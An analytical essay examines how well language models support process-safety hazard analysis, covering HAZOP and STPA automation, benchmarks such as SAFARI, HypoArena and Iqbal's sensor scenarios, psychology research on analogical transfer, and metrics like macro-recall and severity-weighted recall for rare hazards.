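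Measuring realism by closeness to a real report is a poor test of foresight. A scenario that duplicated a held-out report would get a perfect score, while a generator that produced the Hawaii explosion in 2015 would have scored badly because little in the record resembled it. The researchers acknowledge that an event can be plausible without resembling any in the test set, and suggest expert ratings as a remedy. Another remedy would be to split the reports by date, generate scenarios from the older ones, and check whether the combinations in them turn up in later reports more often than random combinations do.

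The choice of corpus also limits the scenarios. Almost everyone who files a voluntary report survived the event, so the combinations most likely to kill a crew are underrepresented both in the material HaGen recombines and in the reports used to test it.

### A HAZOP on one vessel

A HAZOP starts from the design of a process. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people, including design engineers and operating staff, under an experienced chair who is independent of the operator. The team takes one pipe or vessel at a time and states what it should do. It then applies guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to quantities such as flow and temperature. Each pairing describes a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and whether existing safeguards are enough.

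A chemical reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, makes a good example. It exploded on December 19, 2007, killing four people and injuring 32, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The board found no evidence that T2 had ever done a HAZOP, as ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023) notes. One line of the study might have looked like this:

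| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | The reactor's cooling system |
| Intention | Water carries away the heat of the reaction |
| Parameter | Flow of cooling water |
| Guide word | No |
| Deviation | No cooling water reaches the reactor |
| Causes | Blocked supply pipe; failed valve |
| Consequence | The temperature passes 390°F (199°C), a second reaction starts, and the pressure bursts the reactor |
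| Safeguards | A relief valve too small for a runaway reaction; no backup cooling |
| Action | Add backup cooling; fit a larger relief valve |

The causes and the temperature come from EHS Today's *CSB*, which reported the board's conclusions. The state of the safeguards comes from H2Tools, a website of hydrogen safety lessons. The reactor burst about ten minutes after the first report of a cooling problem.

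Past accidents are most useful for the list of causes. A team that thinks mainly about broken equipment may list only failures of the pipe and the valve. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes a reactor in which operators set the steam and cooling water by hand, relying on experience. They left the heating on too long and started the cooling too late. That case adds a human cause to the list and suggests another line of the study, for the guide word "late". The reactor had only one temperature sensor, so the team could also ask what would happen if it gave a false reading.

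Records can also help predict consequences. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* describes a 1998 runaway reaction at a Morton International plant in New Jersey that overpressured a 2,000-gallon reactor and injured nine people. It was an available precedent for T2. Official guidance encourages research into past incidents. For example, Safe Work Australia's *Safety Assessment* covers previous major incidents and near misses in its chapter on identifying hazards.

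The T2 table is easy to fill in now because the investigation is finished. At the design stage, the consequence would have been the hard entry. Any team that applies the guide word "more" to temperature will ask what happens above the normal range, but the guide word does not reveal that a second reaction starts there. Someone has to know this or test for it, and T2 had done no reactive chemical testing during design, according to H2Tools.

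A HAZOP looks for departures from the intended operation, so it can also miss a hazard in the intended operation itself. The Hawaii tank was meant to store an explosive mixture. Considering "more oxygen" or "less hydrogen" would have directed attention to changes in a gas that was already dangerous. A good team would probably have objected as soon as somebody described the tank's purpose, before reaching the first guide word.

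HAZOP teams also tend to consider one deviation at a time, because there are too many combinations to discuss. A plant with 20 parts, five parameters for each part and six guide words would have 600 deviations, but 179,700 pairs of deviations. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* notes that traditional studies generally treat causes as independent accidents, and that engineers design safeguards on the same assumption. Recombining coded reports addresses this gap by generating combinations of factors.

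Language models may share the weakness. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models caught nearly every reading that broke its own limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was still within its limit. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old, and how soon to warn is partly a matter of judgment. Still, a hazard that appears only when several acceptable readings are combined is a good example of a non-obvious one.

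### Automating the worksheet

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write about 200 HAZOP worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Few industrial HAZOPs are available to check the results against, so Liang and Sin relied on comparisons between workflows and on experts' opinions.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared language models' HAZOP worksheets with an expert's in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, which Safety Science first released in 2025. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and a standard prompt. All four models' worksheets were very similar to the expert's, with F1 scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in them were valid.

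The two results are compatible because the F1 score measured similarity to the expert's worksheet, and HAZOP worksheets are so repetitive that an entry attributing high pressure to the wrong valve uses much the same words as a correct one. As in HaGen, finding a real hazard that the expert had missed would not raise the score. Validity is more informative, but like precision, it does not count the hazards the models missed.

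Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet on average. Even at the top validity rate of 37%, only about 13 of those would be valid, and an engineer would have to reject the other 21. The safeguards were mostly procedural, such as instructions and checks, with too few changes to the equipment. For T2, such a safeguard might have been to watch the temperature closely, which would have been little help to operators with ten minutes left and no backup cooling. The test used a single diagram and models that are now outdated, so 37% is not a good estimate of what current models can do.

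None of the four models had accident records to draw on. Jamieson describes HAZOP.AI, a commercial tool that does use them, in *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*. It takes a description of the equipment and chemicals, retrieves related incidents from a database, identifies their causes and turns them into questions for the HAZOP team. For the T2 reactor, a question might be "What happens if the operator opens the cooling water late?" This seems a sensible use of an accident corpus, because people who know the plant still make the judgment. Jamieson, whose company makes the tool, reports no measured results and says it sometimes suggested failure modes that were not credible.

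The order of work may matter as much as the quality of the draft. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from a model's analysis spend most of their time checking it, and find it harder to think of hazards that do not fit its categories. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 70% of the hazards and a model would find 40%, independently of each other. If they work separately and then merge their lists, they find

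1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.82,

or 82%. If reading the model's draft first lowers the engineer's own share to 50%, the same formula gives 70%, and the model has contributed nothing. These figures are invented, and Siddique's argument is theoretical too, supported by research on automation in other fields. But asking engineers to write their own list first costs little.

### Rating the hazards in cars

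The largest test on real hazard analyses comes from the car industry. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers describe what could happen if a function of the car went wrong and rate the risk. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects. All involve the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody requested. They differ in circumstances such as the road, the weather, the speeds and who else is nearby. The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases, giving each model three similar solved cases as examples.

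The model first had to describe the hazardous event, the physical consequence and the people at risk. The prompt already named the malfunction and the hazard to the vehicle, so the task tested whether the model could work out consequences rather than discover a hazard. Another language model compared the answers with the engineers' and scored them from 0 to 1. Most models scored above 0.9 on identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 on the causal chain of the event. That low score seems hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that models often write plausible hazard descriptions.

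Part of the explanation may be that the engineers' answers contain details the models could not easily supply. In one example, the engineers described the car hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead on a downhill road. The model described a rear-end collision on a straight road. It left out the distance, which was in the scenario, but the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it does not mention a slope.

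The model then had to rate exposure (how often the situation arises), severity, and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid harm). A lookup table in the standard converts these three ratings into a safety level. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings by macro-F1, which averages F1 scores across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. They also wrote a few simple rules for comparison, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. They prompted each of the nine models in two ways, for 18 settings in all.

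| Rating | Best model | Simple rules | Settings that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Safety level | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The reviewing engineers agreed about 90% of the time before they settled their differences, so a lack of right answers does not fully explain the low scores. The models did worse when asked to write out their reasoning. Across all nine, the share of safety-relevant cases they placed in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

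These results also matter for HaGen and automated HAZOPs, which produce long lists that somebody has to rank. The models tested, including GPT-5.5, were poor at ranking even within a single well-studied malfunction. Wu and colleagues did not try fine-tuning on the 1,600 training cases, which might well help because some of the difficulty is learning how the industry applies the standard.

### Hazards without a broken part

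System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for possible accidents, including those in which every component works as designed. Engineers list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each could happen.

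STPA suits the Hawaii case better than HAZOP does. In STPA's terms, the supervisor was a controller and the crack in the small vessel was feedback. The supervisor gave the command to stop using the small vessel but did not give the same command for the tank. An analyst could have asked in advance what would happen if nobody stopped work after a warning, without knowing anything about gauges.

The method produces a lot of text, so automating it is attractive. Twenty commands can give 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe actions and 50 scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes. Reviewers rated 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. But the prompt also listed hazards from other systems, and 22 of the scenarios were about those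 hazards, including one about a satellite that fails to collect data. The reviewers rated all 22 useful, so their standard must have been generous. The wheel brake example also came from a published handbook that GPT-4o may have been trained on.

Other studies were less favourable. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to do an STPA without human help. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. They derived principles for the tool that raised its average safety score by about 80% on adversarial tests. The score measures how safely the tool behaves, so the increase does not show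 that the tool finds more hazards.

HAZOP and STPA also need a description of the system that stays fixed long enough to analyse. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that robots that take open-ended instructions don't meet this requirement, because each instruction can create a task that nobody listed. It proposes reasoning about combinations of attributes instead. The same difficulty would arise with a laboratory agent that writes its own procedures.

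### New mechanisms or new combinations?

The coded part of HaGen's output can contain only new combinations of factors, because the factors come from fixed lists. Its developers define "novel" as a plausible combination that nobody has listed before, and exclude previously unknown failure modes. The written account could in principle contain a new mechanism, but that would lower its realism score, and no expert read the accounts to look for one.

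Systematic methods can go further because the answer to a guide word can come from physics or an experiment as well as from an accident report. A test of T2's chemicals above their normal temperature could have revealed the second reaction even if no plant had ever exploded that way. A language model that fills in the worksheet can draw only on what it has read, so it can suggest a mechanism that is missing from the accident record but probably not one that is unknown to science. None of the HAZOP or STPA studies counted how many of a model's valid suggestions were missing from the experts' analysis, which would be the most direct evidence that a model can find either kind of mechanism.

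New combinations of known hazards may be enough for most purposes. Static electricity, hydrogen and closed steel tanks were all familiar in 2015, as were runaway reactions in 2007. In both cases, people failed to recognise a known mechanism in an unfamiliar setting. Siddique is more pessimistic, arguing that experience and judgment come from seeing one's own predictions succeed or fail, so a model can't gain them by retrieving more information. That may be true of rating risks, which the models in SAFARI did badly, but it seems less true of suggesting causes, because one well-chosen accident report can add a cause to the worksheet.

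A model could also help by pointing out what nobody knows. For the T2 reactor, the most useful entry would have been that nobody had tested the mixture above its normal temperature. A model can identify a missing test without predicting its result. The published evaluations give no credit for such an entry, because they compare the output with real reports or experts' finished worksheets, or check whether each suggested hazard is valid.

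## Whether lessons carry over to new procedures

A person or model can add a cause from an accident report to a HAZOP worksheet only after recognizing that it applies to the work at hand. It is hard to tell from most published results whether language models can recognize this, because the tests measure an easier skill.

### Recall, diagnosis and foresight

People often run together three tasks that demand quite different things of a model. The table shows each of them for the Hawaii explosion.

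| Task | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A question about a known accident | What ignited the gas in the Honolulu laboratory in 2016? |
| Diagnosis | Facts that people gathered after an accident | A tank of hydrogen and oxygen burst when someone touched its gauge. It had no grounding wire. What could have caused this? |
| Foresight | A procedure, before work starts | We will mix hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide in one tank and feed it to a bioreactor. What could go wrong? |

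Only foresight counts as anticipation, because in diagnosis the model is told that something went wrong and is given facts chosen by investigators who also knew this. In foresight, the model must first decide whether anything is wrong at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one procedure in 1,000 has a fatal flaw, and that a model flags 90% of the flawed procedures and 5% of the sound ones. In 1,000 procedures it would flag on average 0.9 flawed ones and about 50 sound ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. A test made up entirely of accidents could not reveal this problem, because it would include no sound procedures.

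Most of the results so far do not come from tests of foresight. The Oak Ridge team's questions about incident records tested recall, while SafeSceneReason and the investigations that Bi and colleagues used mainly tested diagnosis. The French cross-sector study did not test recall, diagnosis or foresight. LabSafety Bench's hazard questions came closer to testing foresight.

### Diagnosis with the conclusions removed

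The strongest evidence on diagnosis comes from HypoArena, a benchmark that *Before the Action* introduced in July 2026. It has 988 cases in six fields, including biomedicine, finance and computer failures. The 103 safety cases come from CSB and US transportation accident reports released in 2025 or later.

GPT-5.4 built each safety case by rewriting an official report as a plain factual record. It was told to keep the timeline, instrument readings, maintenance history, earlier near misses and physical evidence, and to remove the probable cause, the recommendations and any causal wording, including the word "caused". An auditing agent sent the draft back if it revealed the answer or contained too little detail. GPT-5.4 then used the report's analysis to write a separate list of about four official hypotheses per case, each with its evidence. The 15 models under test saw only the factual record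 and had to propose their own hypotheses.

Several hypotheses can be reasonable on the same facts, so the researchers compared answers instead of marking them right or wrong. A language model, Seed 2.0 Pro, judged two sets of hypotheses at a time, with their sources hidden. The criteria included how well each set fitted the facts, how many distinct directions it covered and how useful it would be to an investigator. The model gave one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one set to a clear win for the other. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, because such judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first or last. The researchers also included the official hypotheses in these comparisons, without labelling them.

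A statistical model turned the verdicts into ratings. If two competitors have strengths a and b, the chance that the judge prefers the first is

a ÷ (a + b + t√(ab)),

where t is larger when ties are common. The rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1500.

The table gives the leading safety results under four scoring methods. The first column shows the main method. The second expands the pool of competitors with a version of each model that worked through structured steps. The third uses a different judge, MiMo-V2-Pro. In the fourth, Seed 2.0 Pro scored each set individually from 1 to 5.

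| Source of the hypotheses | Main rating | Larger pool | Second judge | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1722 | 1698 | 1610 | 4.62 |
| Official reports | 1674 | 1646 | 1567 | 4.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1668 | 1654 | 1574 | 4.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1634 | 1609 | 1569 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1631 | 1611 | 1542 | 4.66 |

In the main rating, the official hypotheses came second to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. That lead means very little. If the scale works as in chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, six points give a 51% chance of winning a comparison, ignoring ties. The lead also reversed in the larger pool and with the second judge. The official hypotheses came first by a wide margin when scored directly. The two judges agreed on only about 66% of individual safety comparisons, though they ranked the models in much the same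 order.

A more basic problem is that the judge had no access to the official cause. It chose the set of hypotheses that looked better given the facts, so a model could win while missing what happened. Sonnet's score of 1722 shows that a model can write hypotheses that a language model rates as highly as the investigators' own. The score doesn't measure how often Sonnet found the cause, and the smaller test by Bi and colleagues is a better guide to that.

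Human experts checked some of HypoArena's cases from biomedicine, finance and social science, but none from its safety part. They passed 92% of the 60 cases they audited, and in 1,500 comparisons their ranking of the models closely matched the judge's.

Even a perfect score would fall short of foresight. GPT-5.4's instructions also told it to keep warning signs that nobody acted on and safeguards that failed to prevent the outcome. A record of the Hawaii explosion that followed these instructions would include the electric shocks, the crack in the small vessel and the missing grounding wire, all within a few pages. The researcher's plan from November 2015 didn't mention the shocks or the crack because they hadn't happened yet.

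*Before the Action* also let the models choose from 12 structured techniques borrowed from intelligence analysis, such as drawing up a chronology or listing rival explanations and checking each against the evidence. Averaged over all six fields, the techniques raised Kimi K2.5's score by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 58. They helped more in the safety cases, possibly because safety investigation has well-established procedures. Twelve of the 15 models improved there. Kimi K2.5 gained 193 points, while Opus lost nine and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash lost 24 each.

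In some of the logs the researchers read, the method failed because a model produced a rich set of ideas in the intermediate steps and then dropped most of them from its final answer. Anyone who uses such steps to review a procedure for hazards should keep the working notes, since they may include an important hazard that the final answer leaves out.

### Warnings before anyone is hurt

Iqbal's study of sensor readings comes closer to foresight, because nothing has gone wrong yet. In 20 of its 60 scenarios, several readings are high at once but each is within its limit. In one, the air contains carbon monoxide at 56 parts per million (ppm) against a limit of 70, carbon dioxide at 1,640 ppm against 2,000, fine particles at 44 micrograms per cubic metre against 55, and organic vapours at 810 parts per billion against 1,000. For substances with similar effects on the body, occupational hygienists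 add up the exposures:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Each C is a concentration and each L is its limit. A total above 1 is a cause for concern. Here the total is 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81, or 3.23.

The five models typically listed each reading as safe and concluded that the room was safe. Iqbal writes in the summary that the models gave no precautionary warning, but in the detailed results describes warnings as "rare or absent". GPT-4o and Kimi scored 0 for the actions they recommended in these scenarios. DeepSeek scored 0.592 out of 1, so it must quite often have suggested something sensible, such as ventilation.

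The scoring also has problems. Iqbal says the models correctly described every reading as within its limit, yet their scores for comparing readings with limits in these scenarios averaged between 0 and 0.29. The limits are doubtful too. Iqbal gives 70 ppm of carbon monoxide as the US level that is immediately dangerous to life, but that level is 1,200 ppm. The federal workplace limit is 50 ppm averaged over eight hours, so 56 ppm is already above it. The sum also treats particles and gases as if they harmed the body in the same way. A room like this one deserves a warning, so the failure is probably real, but the study is weak evidence of how often it happens.

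Nobody appears to have repeated these scenarios with current models. The closest recent test, *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026), used five-second stretches of 925 real video clips, many of them from dashboard cameras. Six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, had to decide whether to issue a warning and how high the risk was. For 180 of the clips, three people did the same task with exactly the same frames.

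One measure was how reliably people and models rated the risk higher just after a hazard appeared than just before. Guessing would score 0.5. People averaged 0.73, and the models scored 0.06 to 0.18 lower, with Astra and Argon the closest to people. The weaker models warned either too early or too rarely. A second before the hazard's marked onset, Opus 5.5 was already warning on 57% of clips, compared with 25% for people. Half a second before the accident, Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL warned 19% of the time, compared with 84% for people.

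Vasileva then checked whether the models were warning for the right reason, using video-editing software on 207 of the accident clips. One version of each clip erased the road user who was about to be involved in the accident, and a control version only changed that road user's colour. Half a second before the crash, Astra's warning rate was 62 percentage points lower on the erased versions than on the recoloured ones. Some of the edits had failed, and on 81 clips where an audit confirmed that the road user was gone, the difference was 77 points. Opus 5.5's warning rate fell by 62 points on those 81 clips, but it still warned on 25 of them. A person who watched the clips without knowing the models' answers agreed with only three of those 25 warnings.

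So current models respond to the hazard itself, at least when it is in view and seconds away. A written procedure is harder in one respect, because the hazard may be months away and each line may look safe on its own. The models also had no accident report to learn from, so the test measured whether they could foresee a hazard, but not whether they could apply lessons from earlier accidents.

### Why people miss useful cases

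Using an old accident to foresee a new one is a form of analogy. Since at least 1980, psychologists have studied why people are bad at it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they passed through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only about 8% of students found it unaided.

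In one experiment, students memorised three stories and then tried to solve a puzzle. In one story, a general cannot send his whole army down a single mined road to a fortress, so he sends small groups down many roads to meet there. Of the 12 students given a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the puzzle. Only three of the 15 without the hint solved it, although the two groups remembered the story equally well. The groups were small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if people do better with the hint, they were able to use the earlier case but had trouble retrieving it.

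Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, later tested which similarities bring a case to mind. They distinguished structural features, which affect whether the solution works, from surface features, which do not. They wrote four versions of a story about repairing the filament inside a sealed light bulb by aiming several weak beams at it. The beams were either lasers, which resemble the doctor's rays in the tumour puzzle, or ultrasound. Weak beams were used either because a strong one would break the glass, which matches the danger to healthy tissue, or because no machine could produce a strong one, which has no parallel in the puzzle. About 15 students read each version before trying the tumour puzzle.

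| Version of the story | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Lasers, weak machines | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% |

Replacing lasers with ultrasound made no difference to the solution, but it roughly halved the number of students who used the story unprompted. The change had little effect once students had the hint. The mismatch in structure reduced success both before and after the hint.

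In an accident, a structural feature is one that affects whether the harm happens. The same feature can be structural in one comparison and superficial in another. The name of the gas is a surface detail when silane replaces hydrogen, since both burn, but it is structural when nitrogen, which does not burn, replaces hydrogen. Someone in Hawaii who had once read about the New Jersey cylinder would have been in the same position as the students with the ultrasound story, or a worse one, because the trade and the town were different too. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) write in *Reviving inert knowledge* that most remindings seem to depend largely on surface similarities such as characters and settings. The highway accident study showed that similarity search has the same bias.

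Comparing similar cases is a partial remedy. Holyoak and Koh describe earlier experiments in which students read two stories with the same solution and wrote down what the stories had in common. These students were more likely to solve the tumour puzzle, with or without a hint. Gentner and colleagues likewise found that drawing out the shared principle helps people recall past events that match in structure. An accident index could therefore store the Hawaii and New Jersey reports together under one statement of their shared mechanism.

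### Analogy in language models

A model given the right report is in roughly the same position as the students after the hint, because it only has to apply the case, not find it. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether models can apply a rule to unfamiliar material, mostly using letter puzzles. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) recount the dispute in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell sharply while people did about as well as before. This suggested that the models had relied on familiar sequences.

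Long and colleagues gave five recent models 1,200 such problems in a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z, for example, moving the last letter of "m q a" on by one gives "m q t". GPT-5.4 got 99% right, and 97% when the rules used every second letter. Kimi K3 got 91% and 85%. GLM-5.3 got 59% and 30%, and the second figure is below the 51.5% that people scored in an earlier study. The best models have therefore largely overcome this objection, but not all recent models have.

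Letter puzzles leave out most of what makes it difficult to apply lessons from accidents. In a puzzle, the example appears beside the problem, every letter is relevant, and there is always a rule to apply. A procedure has hundreds of details, and a past accident often has no bearing on it.

Evidence from richer material is mixed. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), people and language models borrowed ideas from one subject to invent something in another. The first author rated 1,400 of the ideas for depth and found that most of the human ideas borrowed an appearance, while most of the models' ideas borrowed a mechanism or a way of organising something. This is encouraging, but the task told participants to borrow, and the ratings came from one person. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) is less encouraging. When a model failed an analogy, the researchers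 swapped in the example from an analogy it had solved. This changed the model's behaviour in at most 38.4% of cases, which they take as a sign that models still struggle to apply a relation to new material.

### A matched test of transfer

Holyoak and Koh's design adapts well to accident reports. The version below uses the Hawaii explosion, with a glassblowing studio as the new setting. Each of the four plans would be a full procedure of several pages, so the important detail does not stand out.

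| Setting | Mechanism present | Mechanism absent |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory growing bacteria | Hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, mixed in one ungrounded tank | The same tank and gauge, holding 2% hydrogen in nitrogen, with no oxygen |
| Glassblowing studio | Propane and oxygen, mixed in one ungrounded tank so that the torch needs only one hose | Propane and oxygen in separate cylinders, with valves that stop gas flowing back |

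The laboratory plan without the mechanism tests whether a model is merely reacting to words. It shares nearly everything with the Hawaii report, including the hydrogen, but the gas in the tank cannot ignite. A good answer leaves out an explosion inside the tank but doesn't call the plan hazard-free, because leaking nitrogen can still suffocate people.

The model would review each plan three times in separate sessions: once with no report, once with the Hawaii report, and once with an equally long report of an unrelated accident, such as a fall from a scaffold. The unrelated report shows how much of any change comes just from reading about an accident. The question should be open, such as "What could go wrong?", with a limit of perhaps five answers so that the model can't score higher by listing more hazards. Graders who don't know which report, if any, the model read would count a warning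 if it mentions an explosion of the stored gas or proposes a safeguard that would prevent one, even if it doesn't identify the official cause.

The next table shows four possible patterns of results, with invented figures. The figures are the percentages of reviews that warn of an explosion, first without the Hawaii report and then with it.

| Pattern | Studio, mixed gases | Studio, separate gases | Laboratory, harmless gas |
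|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 40 → 80 | 5 → 8 | 5 → 8 |
| General alarm | 40 → 80 | 5 → 45 | 5 → 45 |
| Matching on the surface | 40 → 42 | 5 → 6 | 5 → 50 |
| Knowledge the model already had | 96 → 97 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |

A single number summarises the studio results:

transfer gain = (rise in warnings with the mechanism present) − (rise with it absent).

In the first row this is (80 − 40) − (8 − 5), or 37 points. In the second row it is 0, although the model caught as many of the dangerous plans. To count as transfer, the gain should also be clearly larger than that from the unrelated report, and false warnings about the harmless laboratory tank should stay rare.

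The last row is the most likely outcome for these plans with current models, which already recognize that propane and oxygen can explode. The test needs lessons that a model does not apply unprompted. A better lesson from the Hawaii report is that a small ignition in one vessel is a reason to stop using every vessel with the same contents. The studio's plan could mention in passing that a smaller tank of the same mixture gave a loud crack last week and that the team has set it aside. In the matched plan, the small tank would have held only compressed air. A model that had learned the lesson would halt work on the large tank only in the first case.

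A single accident involving static electricity is not enough, because a model might happen to do well or badly on that hazard. Rewording the same plans many times would not help much, since every version tests the same mechanism. If each of n accidents supplies one set of plans and the reviews are independent, the standard error of the average transfer gain is at most about 1/√n. A hundred accidents would then give a margin of error of up to 20 points either way, which is small enough to detect a gain of 37 points but not one of 10. The accidents should also be recent enough that their reports were not in the model's training data.

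A model that is given the relevant report doesn't have to notice for itself that an earlier case applies, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do. A further condition could test this ability by giving the model a searchable collection of several thousand reports that includes the relevant one, without hinting that it is there. If the transfer gain were large with the report in the input but small with the collection, the model's weakness would be in finding the case, and better search would help. If the gain were small in both conditions, better search would achieve little.

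No published study appears to have run such a test, though several have used parts of it. Vasileva compared matched scenes with and without the hazard but supplied no accident reports. Zhou and colleagues compared answers with and without extra text, but the text was general safety guidance and the scenarios had no matching versions without the hazard. SafeSceneReason trained a model on accident reports, then tested it on questions about other finished reports. Combining these parts should not take much work. Vasileva needed video-editing software and a human audit to remove a hazard from a scene, but in a written procedure, changing the list of gases can be enough.

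## Measuring coverage of rare hazards

A model that correctly applies the lesson of the Hawaii explosion to a glassblowing studio may still miss most of the other hazards there. Anyone who relies on its reviews needs to know what share of the hazards it finds. That share is hard to measure for rare hazards because any test contains few of them, and its writers may have overlooked some too.

### Why averages hide rare hazards

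Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of how well a program detects rare hazards. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) includes 200 real patient encounters, of which 12 involved a clinical hazard. A program that always answered "no hazard" would be right in 188 of them, or 94%, but would miss every hazard. Across a set of 400 cases, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B caught 45% of the hazards and correctly cleared 84% of the harmless cases. At those rates, its accuracy on the 200 real encounters would be about 82%, 12 points lower than that of the program that always answered "no hazard".

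Recall avoids this problem because it counts only the real hazards. But overall recall mostly reflects the common ones, so testers should also calculate it for each class:

recall for a class = hazards of that class found ÷ hazards of that class present.

In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (2020), Uddin, Albert and colleagues show how much hazard classes can differ. Seventeen safety professionals first listed the hazards in each of 16 photographs of building work. The researchers then gave each of 287 US construction workers two of the photographs and asked them to identify all the hazards.

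| Class of hazard | Hazards in the photographs | Average share of workers who found each one |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 46 | 60% |
| Electrical | 9 | 44% |
| Temperature | 10 | 43% |
| Motion | 27 | 43% |
| Pressure | 5 | 15% |
| Chemical | 13 | 9% |
| Radiation | 5 | 5% |

Recall was 43% averaged over all 115 hazards, but only 31% averaged over the seven classes, as in balanced accuracy. If training raised recall for gravity hazards to 80% while workers stopped noticing radiation, the average over hazards would rise to 51% and hide the loss of a class. The class average, called macro-recall, is more sensitive to such a loss. *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), a test of hazard recognition on construction sites, recommends reporting macro-recall alongside accuracy because inspection archives contain a long tail of rare hazards.

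Macro-recall is also less certain, because a class with five hazards counts as much as one with 46. The 95% interval for pressure hazards, the class that includes compressed gas cylinders, reaches 45%. Uddin and colleagues also left out biological, mechanical and sound hazards, because the photographs contained only five in total across the three classes. This was statistically reasonable, but it removed the rarest classes from the results. A test report should at least give the number of hazards in every class, including classes with too few to score.

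Severity-weighted recall gives more credit for finding the hazards that can do the most harm:

severity-weighted recall = total weight of the hazards found ÷ total weight of all the hazards present.

A procedure might have nine hazards that could cause a small cut, each with a weight of 1, and one that could kill, with a weight of 20. A reviewer who finds only the nine minor hazards has a recall of 90% but a weighted recall of 9/29, or 31%. A reviewer who finds only the deadly hazard has a recall of 10% but a weighted recall of 20/29, or 69%.

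Testers have to choose the weights, and they should do so before they see any answers. People can disagree widely about such judgements. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a UK cancer centre where a team listed the ways that lung radiotherapy could go wrong and rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For half of the 34 failures on the first list, team members' ratings differed by more than five points on at least one scale.

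The weights should also leave out frequency. The usual method multiplies the three ratings. At this centre, calling the wrong patient for treatment scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and ranked 31st of 36, while a positioning error of less than 5 millimetres scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and ranked fourth. With such weights, a model would again score well mainly by finding common problems.

None of these measures penalises a model for listing everything it can think of. For that, testers need

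false alarms per procedure = invalid warnings ÷ procedures reviewed.

Precision is less suitable because it depends on how dangerous the procedure is. A model that gives two invalid warnings has a precision of 80% if it also finds eight real hazards, but 0% if there are none to find. Readers have to deal with two false alarms in both cases, and each could stop work.

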